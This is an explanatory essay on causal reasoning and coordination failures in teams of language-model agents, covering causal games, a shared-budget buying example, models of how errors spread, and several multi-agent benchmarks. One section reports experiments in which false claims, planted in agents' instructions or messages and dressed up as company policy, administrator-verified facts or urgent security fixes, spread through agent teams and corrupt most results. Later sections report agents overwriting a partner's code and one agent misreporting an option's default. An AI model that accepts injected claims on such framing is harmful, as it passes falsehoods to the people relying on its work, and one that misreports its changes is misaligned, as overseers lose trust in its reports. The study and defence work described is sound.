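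*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) turns these diagrams into causal models. In a causal game, the arrows must represent causes, so one can calculate the effect of an intervention. A structural causal game also gives each variable its own noise, as in the clinic model earlier, so one can use it to answer counterfactual questions. Once the agents have chosen their policies, a structural causal game becomes an ordinary structural causal model.

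They also add a node for the policy behind each decision. An experimenter can then intervene on a decision after every agent has settled on a policy, or on a policy before the other agents have chosen theirs. After an intervention on a decision, the other agents may still react to what they see, but they follow their existing policies. When the intervention is on a policy, they know about the change and can adopt new policies in response.

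Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and who may go to university before applying for a job. The worker gains 5 from getting the job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away. The firm sees only whether the applicant has a degree.

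Suppose an intervention on the worker's action forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. The average cost of university is 1.5, so the worker ends up with 3.5 if the firm hires graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. Both outcomes are possible. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing only its own policy. In one equilibrium of this game, no worker goes to university, so the firm loses nothing by having a rule against hiring graduates.

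Now suppose a lottery decides who goes to university, half of all workers go, and the firm knows this. This intervenes on the policy. A degree is no longer evidence of hard work. On average, the firm gains 0.5 by hiring an applicant and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everyone. The worker gets an average of 5 minus half of 1.5, or 4.25.

In a purchasing department, intervening on agent A's action shows what will happen if A places an order this morning, while intervening on A's policy shows what will happen if the company instructs A to order every morning and the other agents find out. Agent B might respond by ordering the evening before. A one-day test of A's new instructions, run before B has noticed them, would miss that response and give the wrong estimate of the policy's effect.

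The better option under one kind of intervention can be the worse one under the other. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) discusses a game in which the first agent has two options, one of which is better for it whatever the second agent does. In ordinary play, the first agent takes this option and earns 2. But if it commits in advance to the worse option, and the second agent knows this, the second agent changes its choice and the first earns 3. An agent that calculated the effects of its actions while holding the other's policy fixed would never discover the benefit of committing.

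In real systems, some agents learn about a change and others don't. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to cover this and give an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners defect, each serves two years. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. The authorities then decide that both will go free if both cooperate, but they tell only Alice. Alice now has some reason to cooperate, while Bob still defects. If we assume she cooperates half the time, the two serve an average of 4.5 years between them instead of 4, and any chance that she cooperates raises the average total. The new rule could have freed them both, but it increases their combined sentence on average because only Alice knows about it. Something similar could happen when a developer updates the instructions of one agent in a team.

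These calculations need a rule for how agents choose their policies. In the examples, each agent picks the best response to the others. Hammond and colleagues allow other rules, such as settling for a good enough result, but the modeller has to supply the rule. Nobody has such a rule for a language model, so a developer would have to estimate it by watching how the agent responds to changes.

### Two buyers and one budget

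In this example, agents A and B buy components for the same company, and each component costs 1. Demand is high in half of the rounds and low in the rest, and both agents can see which. Each agent independently buys 60 components with probability 0.9 when demand is high and 0.1 when it is low. The company's logs come from a period when each agent had its own budget, large enough for every purchase. They record each agent's purchases but not the demand.

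How often does B buy in rounds when A buys? A buys in half of all rounds:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Both buy in 41% of rounds:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

So the share of A's buying rounds in which B also buys is:

P(B buys | A buys) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

By the same method, B buys in only 18% of the rounds in which A does not. Someone reading the logs might conclude that A's purchases prompt B to buy.

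They do not. A buys mostly when demand is high, and high demand makes B buy too. If we intervene and make A buy whatever the demand, A's purchase is no longer evidence of high demand, and the two levels of demand are again equally likely:

P(B buys | do(A buys)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The result is the same if we stop A from buying. With separate budgets, A's purchase has no effect on B at all.

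Now the company gives the agents one budget of 100. Either agent can afford a purchase of 60, but two such purchases would total 120. The influence diagram now has an arrow from A's purchase to the balance. It also has an arrow from the new balance to B's decision if B reads that balance before deciding.

If both agents read the balance before either buys, each sees 100 and acts as before. If the payment system accepts every order and settles the account later, both buy in 41% of rounds, and the company overspends by 20 each time. If B instead reads the balance after A has bought, B sees 40 and cannot buy.

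| Arrangement | B buys if we make A buy | B buys if we stop A from buying | B buys overall | Rounds over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Shared budget, both read first | 50% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Shared budget, B reads after A's turn | 0% | 50% | 9% | 0% |

The 9% in the last row comes from rounds in which A does not buy and B does: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

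In the logs, A's purchase appears to encourage B's, and an agent that took the 82% as a forecast would expect B to buy in most rounds after A has bought. In the new arrangement, where B reads the balance after A's turn, A's purchase prevents B's, so B never buys in those rounds.

An analyst who obtained the demand figures and compared rounds with the same demand would avoid part of this mistake. B buys in 90% of high-demand rounds and 10% of low-demand rounds, whether or not A buys, so A's purchase appears to have no effect on B. That conclusion is correct when the agents have separate budgets but wrong when they share one. No analysis of these logs alone could correct the error, because they contain no round in which A's spending reduced the money available to B. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about models that learn to predict from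 recorded experience, and its theoretical results imply that causal relations are easier to recover when the data cover more interventions and the responses to them.

However, the causal reasoning here is easy and requires no data once the agent is told about the new arrangement. If it knows that both orders come out of the same 100, it can subtract 60 and see that 40 is not enough.

Suppose A bought, and B then read a balance of 40 and bought nothing. The counterfactual probability that B would have bought if A had not is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because A's purchase makes it 90% likely that demand was high. This is higher than the 50% we would get by stopping A from buying in a round picked at random, because A tends to buy in the same rounds that B wants to. Over 100 rounds, A's purchases prevent an average of 41 of the 50 purchases B would otherwise make, leaving 9.

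The case where both agents read the balance before either places an order is harder to classify. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a structural race condition as two agents reading the same version of shared data and both writing to it, without rereading it after the first write. Each agent read the balance accurately, and the balance was enough for either order alone. Requiring an agent to obtain a lock before reading the balance would prevent the overspending.

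Without a lock, better causal reasoning could have prevented the overspending, but it could also have led the agents to buy nothing. B can't see A's order, but if B knows A's policy and sees that demand is high, it can work out that A will buy with probability 0.9, so B's own order would put the company over budget nine times in ten. B would then have good reason to hold back, but A can make the same calculation. If both hold back, the company buys nothing in the rounds when it most needs components, and B's forecast of 0.9 is wrong because A has changed its policy. A rule that A orders first would work better than more accurate forecasts based on each other's old policies.

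## How errors pass from agent to agent and grow

The two buyers went over budget although neither misread anything. In many other failures, one agent makes a mistake, and the damage depends on how the other agents respond to it. Sapkota and colleagues expect poor causal reasoning to turn such mistakes into error cascades. To judge that prediction, we first need to know how often a group would fail because of its size alone.

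### Five agents in a row

Suppose five agents work in a chain. Each makes a mistake in 5% of runs when the work it receives is correct, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that all five agents get their part right is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chain fails in 22.6% of runs. If a check after each agent catches and corrects 60% of mistakes, each agent passes on a mistake of its own in only 2% of runs, and the chain fails in 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of runs.

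Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the general formula. With n agents, an error rate of p and a check that catches a share d of errors, the probability of failure is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Banu states this for agents that work in parallel on separate parts of a task, but the arithmetic is the same for a chain. So n agents without a check fail at most n times as often as one agent. When errors are rare, a check that catches a fraction d of them reduces failures by a factor of about 1/(1 − d), which is 2.5 if d is 60%.

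A single agent that takes five steps with the same error rate fails just as often. The errors also don't have to involve misjudging an effect.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when the agents run on the same language model and may all misread the same ambiguous sentence. Shared mistakes make the chain fail less often than the formula predicts. If all five agents go wrong in the same 5% of runs, the chain fails in only 5% of runs. But shared mistakes are harder to catch. A checking agent that misreads the same sentence will approve the mistake, so a check that catches 60% of mistakes overall may catch almost none of this kind. Voting also becomes less reliable. If five agents each have a 5% error rate, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 5% of the time when they all err together.

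An early mistake can also lead to later ones, because the next agent starts from a false premise. The later mistakes don't change the 22.6% figure, since the run had already failed at the first mistake, but they do affect how wrong the final result is and how easily anyone notices. By the end of the chain, several agents may have repeated the first mistake, and a reader could take their agreement for confirmation.

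### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this kind of repetition much as epidemiologists model an infection. They follow a single false claim through a group of agents that read each other's output. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. For example, an agent that writes code for an outdated data source has adopted the claim that the source is current, even if it never says so.

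Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. In the next round, this becomes:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × fᵢ(t)

fᵢ(t) = 1 − Π (1 − β × sⱼ(t))

Π multiplies the terms for every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the probability that reading one agent that holds the claim makes the reader adopt it, and δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, by forgetting it or correcting itself.

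Because of the product, an agent is more likely to adopt the claim when it reads more adopters. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting the claim. An agent that reads four avoids adopting it only if all four fail to persuade it, which has probability 0.63⁴, so its chance of adoption is 84%.

Suppose five agents all read each other and only one starts with the claim. With β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, each of the others holds the claim with probability 37% after one round and 73% after two. If they had read only the original agent, the probability after two rounds would have been 59%. The difference comes from agents that adopted the claim in the first round and then passed it to each other.

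Four agents that repeat one source provide no more evidence than the source does, but in this model they are almost as persuasive as four separate witnesses. An agent that asked where the others got the claim could discount the repetition. The model has no term for such discounting, since every exposure counts as an independent attempt at persuasion.

Whether an error takes off depends on how fast it spreads while few agents hold it. At that stage the probabilities are small, and we can approximate the product by a sum. In the group of five, each agent reads four others, so if all hold the claim with the same small probability, that probability changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + 4β per round. It grows if 4β is greater than δ. For other groups, we replace the 4 with a number that depends on who reads whom:

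β × ρ(A) > δ

A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. This value is 4 for five agents that all read each other, and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers that do not read one another. By this measure, an error needs half as much persuasiveness per message to start spreading in the fully connected group.

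The threshold is a poor guide for a one-way chain such as the purchasing department's pipeline. In such a chain ρ(A) is 0, which implies that an error can never spread widely, but in Xie and colleagues' tests on a chain of five agents, errors planted at the start reached an average of 92% of the agents. An error can't reinforce itself in a chain, because no agent's output returns to it, but it can still pass from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

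The evidence for the model is also weaker than its close fit suggests. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ separately for four arrangements of five agents, with 20 trials of five rounds each. The predicted share of adopters was typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed share, but they were fitting two adjustable numbers to four points on each curve. The agents in these tests passed on a random codeword, which was neither true nor false, so they had no reason to reject it. The near-zero values of δ are therefore weak evidence of how often agents correct a false claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with actual false claims, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points.

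### What happened to planted errors

Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in teams of three or four agents built with six popular multi-agent frameworks. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams included an agent to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

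The experimenters put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, where developers normally put orders that agents should generally follow. The experiment therefore shows how thoroughly a team passes on what one agent takes as given. It is weaker evidence about errors that an agent makes by itself in the middle of a task.

How far an error spread also depended on where it entered. In two frameworks with a central manager, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error planted with the manager reached every agent. An error planted with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Because a worker's output affects the others only if the manager passes it on, errors do the most damage when the manager makes them, and the manager is also the best place to catch them.

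In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues put false claims into ordinary messages between agents working in teams on data analysis, mathematics problems and science questions. They ran each combination of framework, task type and wording 60 times. A plainly stated falsehood corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly all settings, but in 46.7% of runs when a MetaGPT team worked on mathematics.

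Then they presented the claims as company policy or as verified by an administrator, which corrupted between 85% and 100% of results in five of the six frameworks. Presenting the claim as an urgent security fix worked about as well. CrewAI was more resistant, with at most 51.7% of results corrupted. LangGraph has the same hub-and-worker layout but almost always failed.

The plain and dressed-up claims passed through the same network of agents, and most of the difference came from their wording. The checking agent's approval in the purchasing case works like the phrase about the administrator, by giving the deciding agent a reason to stop asking questions.

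Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as a project builds on them. This is plausible, but their measurement doesn't establish it. They count the rounds of contaminated work before a correction arrives, and find an average of 1.0 when they intervene at step 2 and 3.9 when they intervene at step 6. The count would rise even if a late correction worked perfectly.

### Stopping the spread

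As a defence, Xie and colleagues propose a program that reads every message between agents before it is delivered. The program splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. The developer chooses how the program handles claims that the record does not settle. At the fastest setting, it delivers them with a warning label, while at the strictest it looks up each one in a knowledge base and has a language model judge it. The record also stores where each claim came from, which helps to trace an error to its source.

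On average, the fastest setting kept the planted claim out of the final result in 89% of runs, and the strictest in 94%. Nearly all of these clean results were also usable. Two rival defences kept the claim out of more than three quarters of results, but mostly by disrupting the work, since only 11% and 16% of their runs gave a result that was both clean and usable. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens (word fragments) per good result, compared with 21,200 for the fastest.

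Protection is weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. In LangGraph, the fastest setting protected only 58.3% of runs against claims presented as company policy. The strict setting can verify a claim only if its knowledge base covers the subject, and a company may have no independent record of whether a particular component passed its safety test.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the defence one at a time. With no defence, 2.2% of results stayed clean. When the program checked the claims but could not block or return a message, 3.1% stayed clean, so detecting an error evidently does little good if the message still goes through. The checking also used far more tokens than no defence.

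In the model, the defence works mainly by lowering β. In LangGraph, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 under the fastest setting, and the final share of agents that held the claim fell from 80% to 18%. This did not require any of the agents to understand cause and effect better.

### What the factor of 17.2 means

Experiments with planted errors show what can happen to a team, but they don't measure how much worse teams do in ordinary work. Kim and colleagues address this in the April 2026 version of their study, which covers 260 combinations of a language model, a benchmark and one of five ways of organising the work. One of the five is a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents work without contact and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directs the agents and checks their output. In the decentralised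 arrangement, the agents debate with each other. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator and some direct contact between the agents. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent.

The effect of using a team depended mostly on the task. On questions about company finances, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, independent teams succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was a loss of 0.3%.

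Kim and colleagues looked at the traces to see why. A financial question divides into parts, such as news, official filings and effects on operations, which several agents can research at once. Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes one agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see and a third to craft. The job didn't need dividing, so the team wasted its limited budget on messages. Whoever divided the work planned badly, and the team could lose even if every agent correctly predicted the others' behaviour.

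Kim and colleagues tried to predict success from the language model's general ability, the task, and measurements of how the agents coordinated. Their statistical model explains a modest 37.3% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. Most of that does not come from coordination, since a simpler version with only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%. The full version is better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer language models on a web-browsing benchmark, it wrongly ranked the hybrid arrangement first for all three.

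The study is also known for reporting that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and that centralised coordination limits this to 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimate these factors from the tokens in the traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The first figure does not mean that an independent team gives 17.2 times as many wrong answers.

For wrong answers, there is a task-level factor, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages they report allow a rough check:

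| Arrangement | Average success | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. In the study's worst result, for independent teams in Minecraft, the failure rate rose by a factor of 1.9, from 43.2% to 83.0%. Banu, who used an earlier version of the study, describes the 17.2 figure as a ratio of error rates but warns readers not to insert it into the formula for compounding errors.

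Another reason not to cite the 17.2 as evidence of cascades is that it belongs to the independent teams, whose agents exchange no messages. A mistake by one of those agents can end up in the combined answer, but no other agent can accept it and build on it. Agents that debated with each other had a factor less than half as large. The trace-level factor by itself also did not predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measurements, although it seemed to matter more on tasks that single agents did well on.

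Having an orchestrator or other agents check the work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7% compared with a single agent. Independent teams, which had no such checks, made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. An orchestrator was especially useful against omissions, where an agent ignores something established earlier. In the chain example, each check removed 60% of mistakes. If each removed only 22.7%, the five agents would still fail in 17.9% of runs.

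### Whom to believe

A check by another agent is only as reliable as that agent's judgement about what to believe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments on this with the company's Claude models.

In one experiment, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scouts, scripted programs that each reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said. The experimenters never told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

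Newer models generally did better. In the route-choosing version, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, dropped to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Following that rule requires careful bookkeeping but no causal model of the scouts.

The other experiment presented the opposite problem. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. Individual agents also held facts that no one else had, and these were enough to show which option was right. To succeed, the agents had to mention their private facts and take each other's seriously.

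Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence but failed to pool it when working in groups.

This comes close to a proper test of amplification, but the lone agent started with every fact and the group members did not. The gap therefore measures what the group lost in communication and doesn't show that anyone's reasoning got worse.

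Anthropic points out that telling agents to be more sceptical would help in one experiment and hurt in the other. An agent that discounts a report that only one agent makes is harder for a lying scout to fool, but it is also more likely to dismiss the one agent that knows something important. The liar's reports contradict what others have seen, while a private fact usually adds something the others could not have seen. An agent can often tell the two apart by asking how the source learned what it claims and what the source would have reported if the claim were false.

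### Misplaced trust or poor causal reasoning?

That question about the source is itself a causal one, so cascades are at least partly a matter of causal reasoning. Anyone who can send a message can write that an administrator has verified its contents. An agent that understood well how messages come about would see that the phrase appears whether or not the claim is true, and would give it little weight. A defender of Sapkota and colleagues could fairly count the disguised claims in the experiments by Xie and colleagues as causal failures of this kind.

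But one result from the same experiments suggests that the agents mainly lacked evidence. Xie and colleagues compared their defence, a program with access to a knowledge base, with having each agent review and revise its own output before sending it, which gave the agent another chance to think but no new information. Against the disguised claims, self-review kept fewer than 20% of results clean in all three frameworks, and fewer than 1% in LangGraph. The program usually did far better. The comparison is imperfect because the program could also block messages and the agents couldn't. A better test would be to give the agents themselves the knowledge base and see whether they consult it before accepting a claim that an administrator has supposedly verified.

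Missing checks account for many of the remaining failures. The five-agent chain fails often because nobody checks the work between steps. In the study by Kim and colleagues, factual errors fell where the work was checked. A developer can add such a check without knowing why the errors occur.

The votes on the job candidates are the best place to look for a failure of causal reasoning that appears only in a group. An agent that doesn't mention a decisive fact may not realise that the others lack it, or may wrongly predict that mentioning it won't change the vote. It may also predict the effect correctly and go along with the majority anyway. Anthropic leans towards this last explanation. It concludes, without giving figures, that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that a consensus is not necessarily evidence, but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting".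 Asking each agent for its prediction before it acts would help to tell these explanations apart, as with the two jobs on the shared server.

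## Failures when agents work on the same code at the same time

Software is a good place to look for coordination failures because tests can check whether the combined work meets every agent's requirements. Suppose a program sorts a list of names with one call to a sorting function. One developer asks agent A to make the sorting ignore capitalization, and another asks agent B to support descending order. Each agent replaces the call with a version that passes its own tests, but a merge can't simply keep both versions because they replace the same call. Either agent could have written a single call that does both if it had seen both requests.

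*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair are easy to do correctly on their own, but it is easy to make mistakes when doing them together.

The sorting conflict shows up when someone merges the changes, but *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) describes a conflict that doesn't. One agent's change adds caching, which stores results so that the program can reuse them. This change and another agent's change each pass the tests alone, and Git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes, merges them without reporting a conflict. However, the combined program shows outdated prices. If the second agent has information about the first change while it works, the combination passes.

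### How ParallACT tests pairs of agents

Each pair of tasks starts from a real open-source project. Requirement A comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Requirement B is a new request that another developer might plausibly make about the same code. The researchers wrote 27 of the pairs by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, generated the other 128, which the researchers then reviewed.

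In the 85 contradictory pairs, both agents need to change the same piece of code, as in the sorting example. In the 70 complementary pairs, the agents' work has to fit together. This fails if, for instance, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Every pair, including the contradictory ones, has a solution that satisfies both requirements.

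For a contradictory pair, the original program must fail both sets of tests, and a reference solution for each requirement must pass that requirement's tests. The two reference solutions must fail when combined, whether by applying both sets of edits or by merging them with Git, but a specially written joint solution must pass. For a complementary pair, each reference solution must fail a shared test by itself, and the two combined must pass it.

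These checks partly determine the results, because two agents that don't know about each other will fail a contradictory pair, however well they reason, if both write something close to the reference solutions. It is therefore more informative to ask which changes in working conditions raise their score.

Mediratta and colleagues vary when the agents work, what they can see, and whether they know about each other or can communicate. In a hand-off, agent A finishes and agent B then starts from A's code. In the parallel settings, each agent works in its own copy of the original code. The researchers merge the agents' changes in three ways, one of which uses a small language model to resolve conflicts, and count a success if any of the three results passes. The agents never see the merged program, so they can't repair it.

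The table shows the joint success rates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. It also shows averages across six combinations of coding software and open-weight models, which they ran on all 155 pairs.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
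| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| One hand-off, A then B | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware but no messages | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, messages and each other's requirement | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

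For Opus 4.8, the drop from one agent to two unaware agents is very unlikely to be due to chance on contradictory pairs (p < 0.001) and probably isn't due to chance on complementary pairs (p = 0.02). The hand-off clearly beats unaware parallel work on contradictory pairs (p < 0.001), but its gain on complementary pairs is less certain (p = 0.065). The small gains from awareness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 1.0). With so few pairs, the tests could also miss moderate effects.

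The open-weight models show much the same pattern. Unaware agents did significantly worse than a single agent in all six combinations on contradictory pairs, and in four of the six on complementary pairs. Mediratta and colleagues also report tests that pool the six combinations, but these tests treat six attempts at the same task as independent, so their p-values overstate the certainty of the results.

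### Skill, information and timing

Lack of skill explains little of the drop. The researchers also ran each agent's changes alone against that agent's tests. When unaware Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel, A's changes passed in 68% of contradictory pairs, B's in 92%, and at least one agent's in 98%. Both agents' changes therefore passed when tested separately in 62% of pairs (68 + 92 − 98). A single agent satisfied both requirements equally often, but the merged program passed in only 16% of pairs.

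When the unaware agents could run their own tests as they worked, each agent's changes passed on their own in 98% of pairs, but joint success rose only to 38%. A single agent with access to all the tests reached 98%. That result suggests that many of the single agent's failures without tests came from not knowing exactly what the tests required, rather than from being unable to write the code.

Missing information explains much more. One contradictory pair of tasks concerns a function that checks whether a name is valid in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. A has to make the rules the same in two versions of Python, and B has to add an option for names with dots. Opus 4.8 solved this pair when one agent did both tasks and in every arrangement where the agents took turns, because B could add its option to A's new code. It failed in every parallel setting. In the unaware version, A could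 not have inferred from any causal model, however good, that someone was about to add an option for dots.

A hint about another agent's work is sometimes enough to prevent a conflict. In a complementary pair of requirements about network switches, agent A had to identify the hardware and agent B had to choose software labels based on A's result. When B didn't know that another agent was working on a related requirement, it identified the hardware itself, and its changes conflicted with A's. When B did know, the combined program passed. However, this comparison had only one run per setting, and awareness made little difference on average.

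The largest gain among the parallel settings came from showing each agent the other's requirement. With Opus 4.8, joint success on contradictory pairs rose to 56%, compared with 32% in the best setting that offered only messages (p = 0.002). The added information may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers also changed the instructions in other ways. They told these agents that someone would merge the changes and that both requirements had to hold afterwards, and let them wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Agents in the ordinary messaging settings knew only that another agent was working on a "related requirement", so they had less reason to protect that agent's work. A fairer comparison would state the common goal in every setting.

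Agents also read many messages too late or not at all. Opus 4.8 agents usually sent their first message before they edited anything, but recipients never read about a third of the messages and read only 21% to 23% before their own first edit. More than a quarter of the messages arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents had to run a command to receive messages, and most did so mainly at the start and end of their work.

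A hand-off avoids this problem because B can see what A's code does and doesn't need to know A's requirement in advance. With Opus 4.8, the hand-off used about as many tokens as unaware parallel work, but taking turns means one agent has to wait, as with any schedule or lock.

Even when the agents communicated in time, they often failed to act on what they had agreed. In the ordinary messaging settings, 59% of the conversations about contradictory pairs reached a concrete agreement, for example on names or on who would edit what. But 61% of the runs with such an agreement ended in a merge conflict. Some agents agreed on a design and then edited the same function. Differences in variable names, quotation marks or the order of some lines could alone cause a conflict.

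A better causal model would probably have helped here. Git compares text, so two agents that implement the same design with slightly different code will still produce a conflict. An agent that predicted this would have agreed on who writes the code as well as on the design. Agents that knew each other's requirement put one agent in charge of the disputed code in 85% of their conversations about contradictory pairs. These runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% when nobody was in charge. Part of the difference may be because pairs of tasks with an obvious owner for the disputed code are also easier.

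### Why seeing the edit history led to more overwriting

Mediratta and colleagues found that agents taking turns preserved less of each other's work when they could read the history of edits than when they saw only the current files. The researchers had expected agents to preserve more if they could see who had changed what. They counted an overwrite when an agent removed at least half of the lines that the previous agent had just added. With Opus 4.8, overwrites rose from 15% of hand-offs without the history to 30% with it.

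In another arrangement, each agent had two turns. The share of runs in which one agent added lines, the other removed them and the first put them back rose from 15% to 39%. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The transcripts suggest that agents with the history often compared the earlier edits with their own requirement, took them for a failed attempt at the same task, and replaced them. Agents without the history were more likely to treat the same lines as part of the existing program and extend them. The history also let agents restore an old version with one command.

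The agent that overwrote the code made a causal error because it was wrong about why the code was there. A different developer had asked for something else. An agent adding descending order could have asked why someone trying to reverse a list would write code that ignored capital letters. However, the researchers told the agents only that another agent had already worked in the project and that they should continue from there, not that the other agent had a different requirement. Adding that fact to the instructions would show how much of the overwriting came from poor reasoning and how much from missing information.

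Making the history available affected joint success less than one might expect. Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 54% to 50% on contradictory pairs, which could easily be chance, and stayed at 77% on complementary ones. The average for open-weight models on contradictory pairs fell from 60% to 53%.

ParallACT is strong evidence that agents can do their own jobs well and still fail as a group. It is weaker evidence that they lack a causal model, because agents are never asked, in any of its settings, to predict the result of the merge before they edit.

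### Wrong expectations about a partner

An earlier benchmark, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence of what agents predict, because its agents often wrote down what they expected of each other. Each of its 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries, assigned two agents different features to add to the same program. The researchers checked that the features were compatible by writing and testing one program that included them all, but the reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. The agents knew that they had a partner and could message it at any time. The researchers then merged the agents' changes and ran the tests for both features.

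Two leading models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded less often in pairs than alone. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded in 28% of tasks, compared with 48% for a single agent that had to add both features. For Claude, the rates were 26% and 47%. MiniMax-M2 had the largest drop, from 36% for a single agent to 14% for a pair.

Unread messages can't explain these results, because CooperBench automatically added messages to the text an agent read before its next step, whereas agents in ParallACT had to fetch them. But being able to send messages didn't help in CooperBench. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks both with and without messages, while Claude pairs succeeded in 27.3% without them and 25.9% with them. Newer models may benefit more from messages. In ParallACT, the open-weight models did somewhat better with messages than with awareness alone.

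Messages reduced merge conflicts for most of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude. When an agent shared a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% when it did not. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents were fairly good at agreeing where each would edit, but neglected to agree on what the code should do. The researchers probably contributed to this through their instructions. They told the agents to prevent merge conflicts, share exact line numbers and divide files into sections that didn't overlap, but gave no equally specific instruction to agree on how the combined program should behave.

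A little reasoning would have prevented some of these failures. In one, two agents were extending a function in Jinja, a tool that fills in templates for web pages. The function groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, with the option off by default. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups.

The two agents exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. Agent 1 mentioned the correct default. Agent 2 added both options to its own version to avoid a conflict, then reported the opposite default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, though one of them could have found it by comparing the two statements, without predicting anything complicated.

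To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Broken promises accounted for 32%, and poor communication, such as unanswered questions, for 26%.

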